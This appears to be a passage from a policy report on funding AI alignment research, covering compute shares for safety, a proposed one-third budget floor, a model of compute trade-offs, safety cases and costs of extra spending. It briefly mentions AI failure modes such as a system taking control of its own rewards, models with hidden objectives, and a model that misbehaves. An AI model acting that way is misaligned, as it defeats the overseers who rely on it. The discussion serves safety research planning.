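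Safe Superintelligence Inc, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, shows how hard it can be to separate safety spending from capabilities spending. According to Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, the company intends to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, and has raised a reported $8 billion. Counting all of that as safety spending would add more than five times what the main US donors expect to commit in 2026, but the strict count can't include any of it without a published breakdown.

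The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government require frontier developers to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and publish the code and results. It expects most research to mix safety and capability work. Because the work would be published, a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25% if the system worked.

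Publication could make the research less relevant to a company's real models, because the company might keep its best methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them. The group would let outside auditors approve exceptions to publication. In its projection, the group assumes that a 25% safety share would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% spent on them directly, so about a fifth of the safety compute would serve both purposes. That fraction would vary widely by project. A method for detecting hidden objectives probably does less to advance capabilities than a better way to train a model to follow instructions.

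### A third of research budgets

The best-known proposal for a minimum share comes from Bengio and colleagues. They call on major technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into their list of research problems and into "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". Their list has nine areas:

- oversight and honesty
- robustness in new situations
- interpretability and transparency
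- reducing bias and including the values of different populations
- failures so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system taking control of its own rewards
- tests for dangerous capabilities
- tests of alignment
- assessment of risk in society
- resilience against misuse, including cyberattacks and biological threats

Of the nine areas, oversight, new kinds of failure and tests of alignment clearly belong in the strict count. The other six are broader or serve different purposes, so a company could spend the proposed third of its R&D budget while doing little about misalignment. If it divided the money equally among the nine areas, those three would get 11% of its R&D budget. By the earlier guess, alignment gets 1.5% to 4.5% of Anthropic's R&D compute, so even this part of the proposal would multiply the share by two to seven.

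Spending the full third on safety would be a much bigger change. One-third of the $5.93 billion of compute that Anthropic used for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026 is almost $2 billion, compared with about $360 million for safety at the company's own figure of 6%. Bengio and colleagues give no calculation to support one-third over a fifth or a half. They describe it as comparable to funding for capabilities, but a company that spent everything else on capabilities would still spend twice as much on them as on safety. The figure is better read as a judgement about priorities than as an estimate of the spending required.

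Increasing safety's share also means reducing another. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that begins with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Taking compute from customers reduces the service they get now. Taking it from capability research delays better models, but also gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability arrives. Which option hurts customers less depends on the starting split. In Gan's model, taking compute from capability research hurts them less once that research's share passes about 64%. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers.

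In Gan's central scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The model assumes that safety research lowers the danger, so these results can't show that alignment research works. Under that assumption, though, a fairly modest sacrifice could greatly reduce the risk. Gan also finds that extra safety compute reduces the risk less if much of the progress on safety would happen without it.

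### Safety evidence instead of a spending share

A developer might meet a spending rule by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work or running wasteful experiments. Several proposals would instead make training or release depend on evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues want both a spending rule and a requirement for evidence. They would have developers show that a system will stay within acceptable limits by producing a safety case, a structured argument whose claims others can test. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, as it does for makers of aircraft and medical devices. Until laws are ready, Bengio and colleagues want companies to make "if-then" commitments to take specific measures if a model shows a specific dangerous ability.

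OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. Amodei's proposed legislation would require risk assessments before training and let regulators block a company from training or releasing a model if the risk was unacceptable. It doesn't set a spending share either. Under a plan from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, companies would get incentives to move computing power and staff into safety research or practical uses of existing AI if automated AI research passed a set level of risk.

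The AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk, with independent assessors estimating the danger at each company. It gives the example of an average risk of about 1% a month at each of three companies. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, for an event that could be much worse than a plane crash. The group accepts such a high limit because it thinks even this would be hard to meet during very rapid progress.

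The AI Futures Project concedes that rules based on evidence would encourage companies to keep near-term risk low but might not produce enough long-term alignment research. A developer could pass this year's review by isolating its model better, without learning why it misbehaves. Companies would also press assessors to judge their systems safe, and a wrong judgment could do more damage than a badly spent budget. A modest spending floor could therefore be useful alongside safety cases, mainly to pay for research that no single review requires.

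### What another $100 million could buy

The case for spending an extra $100 million is easier to judge than the case for a one-third share. The table shows four ways to spend that money. The $4 and $150 hourly rates come from the earlier experiment with Claude agents as alignment researchers, and the other prices are assumptions.

| Use of the money | Assumed cost | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at nonprofits and universities | $500,000 a year each, including overheads and some compute | 200 researcher-years |
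| Researchers at a frontier developer | $1.5 million a year each | 67 researcher-years |
| Compute | $2.50 an hour per chip | 40 million chip-hours, or about 4,600 chips for a year |
| AI agents with human review | $4 per agent-hour, plus one hour of review at $150 for every 50 agent-hours | 14 million agent-hours and 143 reviewer-years |

An extra $100 million would be a large change for outside groups, adding 13% to 26% to the estimated $380 million to $770 million that donors are committing to alignment in 2026. Hiring 200 people at once would expand the roughly 530 technical safety researchers outside the biggest developers by more than a third. At its recent growth rate, that group adds only about 110 people a year. Spread over four years, the same money would support 50 people, which the field could absorb much more easily. OpenAI, by contrast, would spend $100 million on compute in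 less than 18 hours at a rate of $50 billion a year.

Splitting the money between rows would probably do more than spending it all on one. Half would pay for 100 researchers for a year, and the other half would give each of them $500,000 of compute, about 40 times a MATS fellow's allowance. That would be enough for serious experiments on medium-sized models, but not for training a frontier model.

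The agents look like the best value for the money, but that depends on how much checking their work needs. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the week's news that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If reviewers had to spend an hour on every 10 agent-hours instead of every 50, the $100 million would buy only about 5 million agent-hours. Checking that work would take 263 reviewer-years, equal to a year's work by half the technical safety researchers outside the biggest developers.
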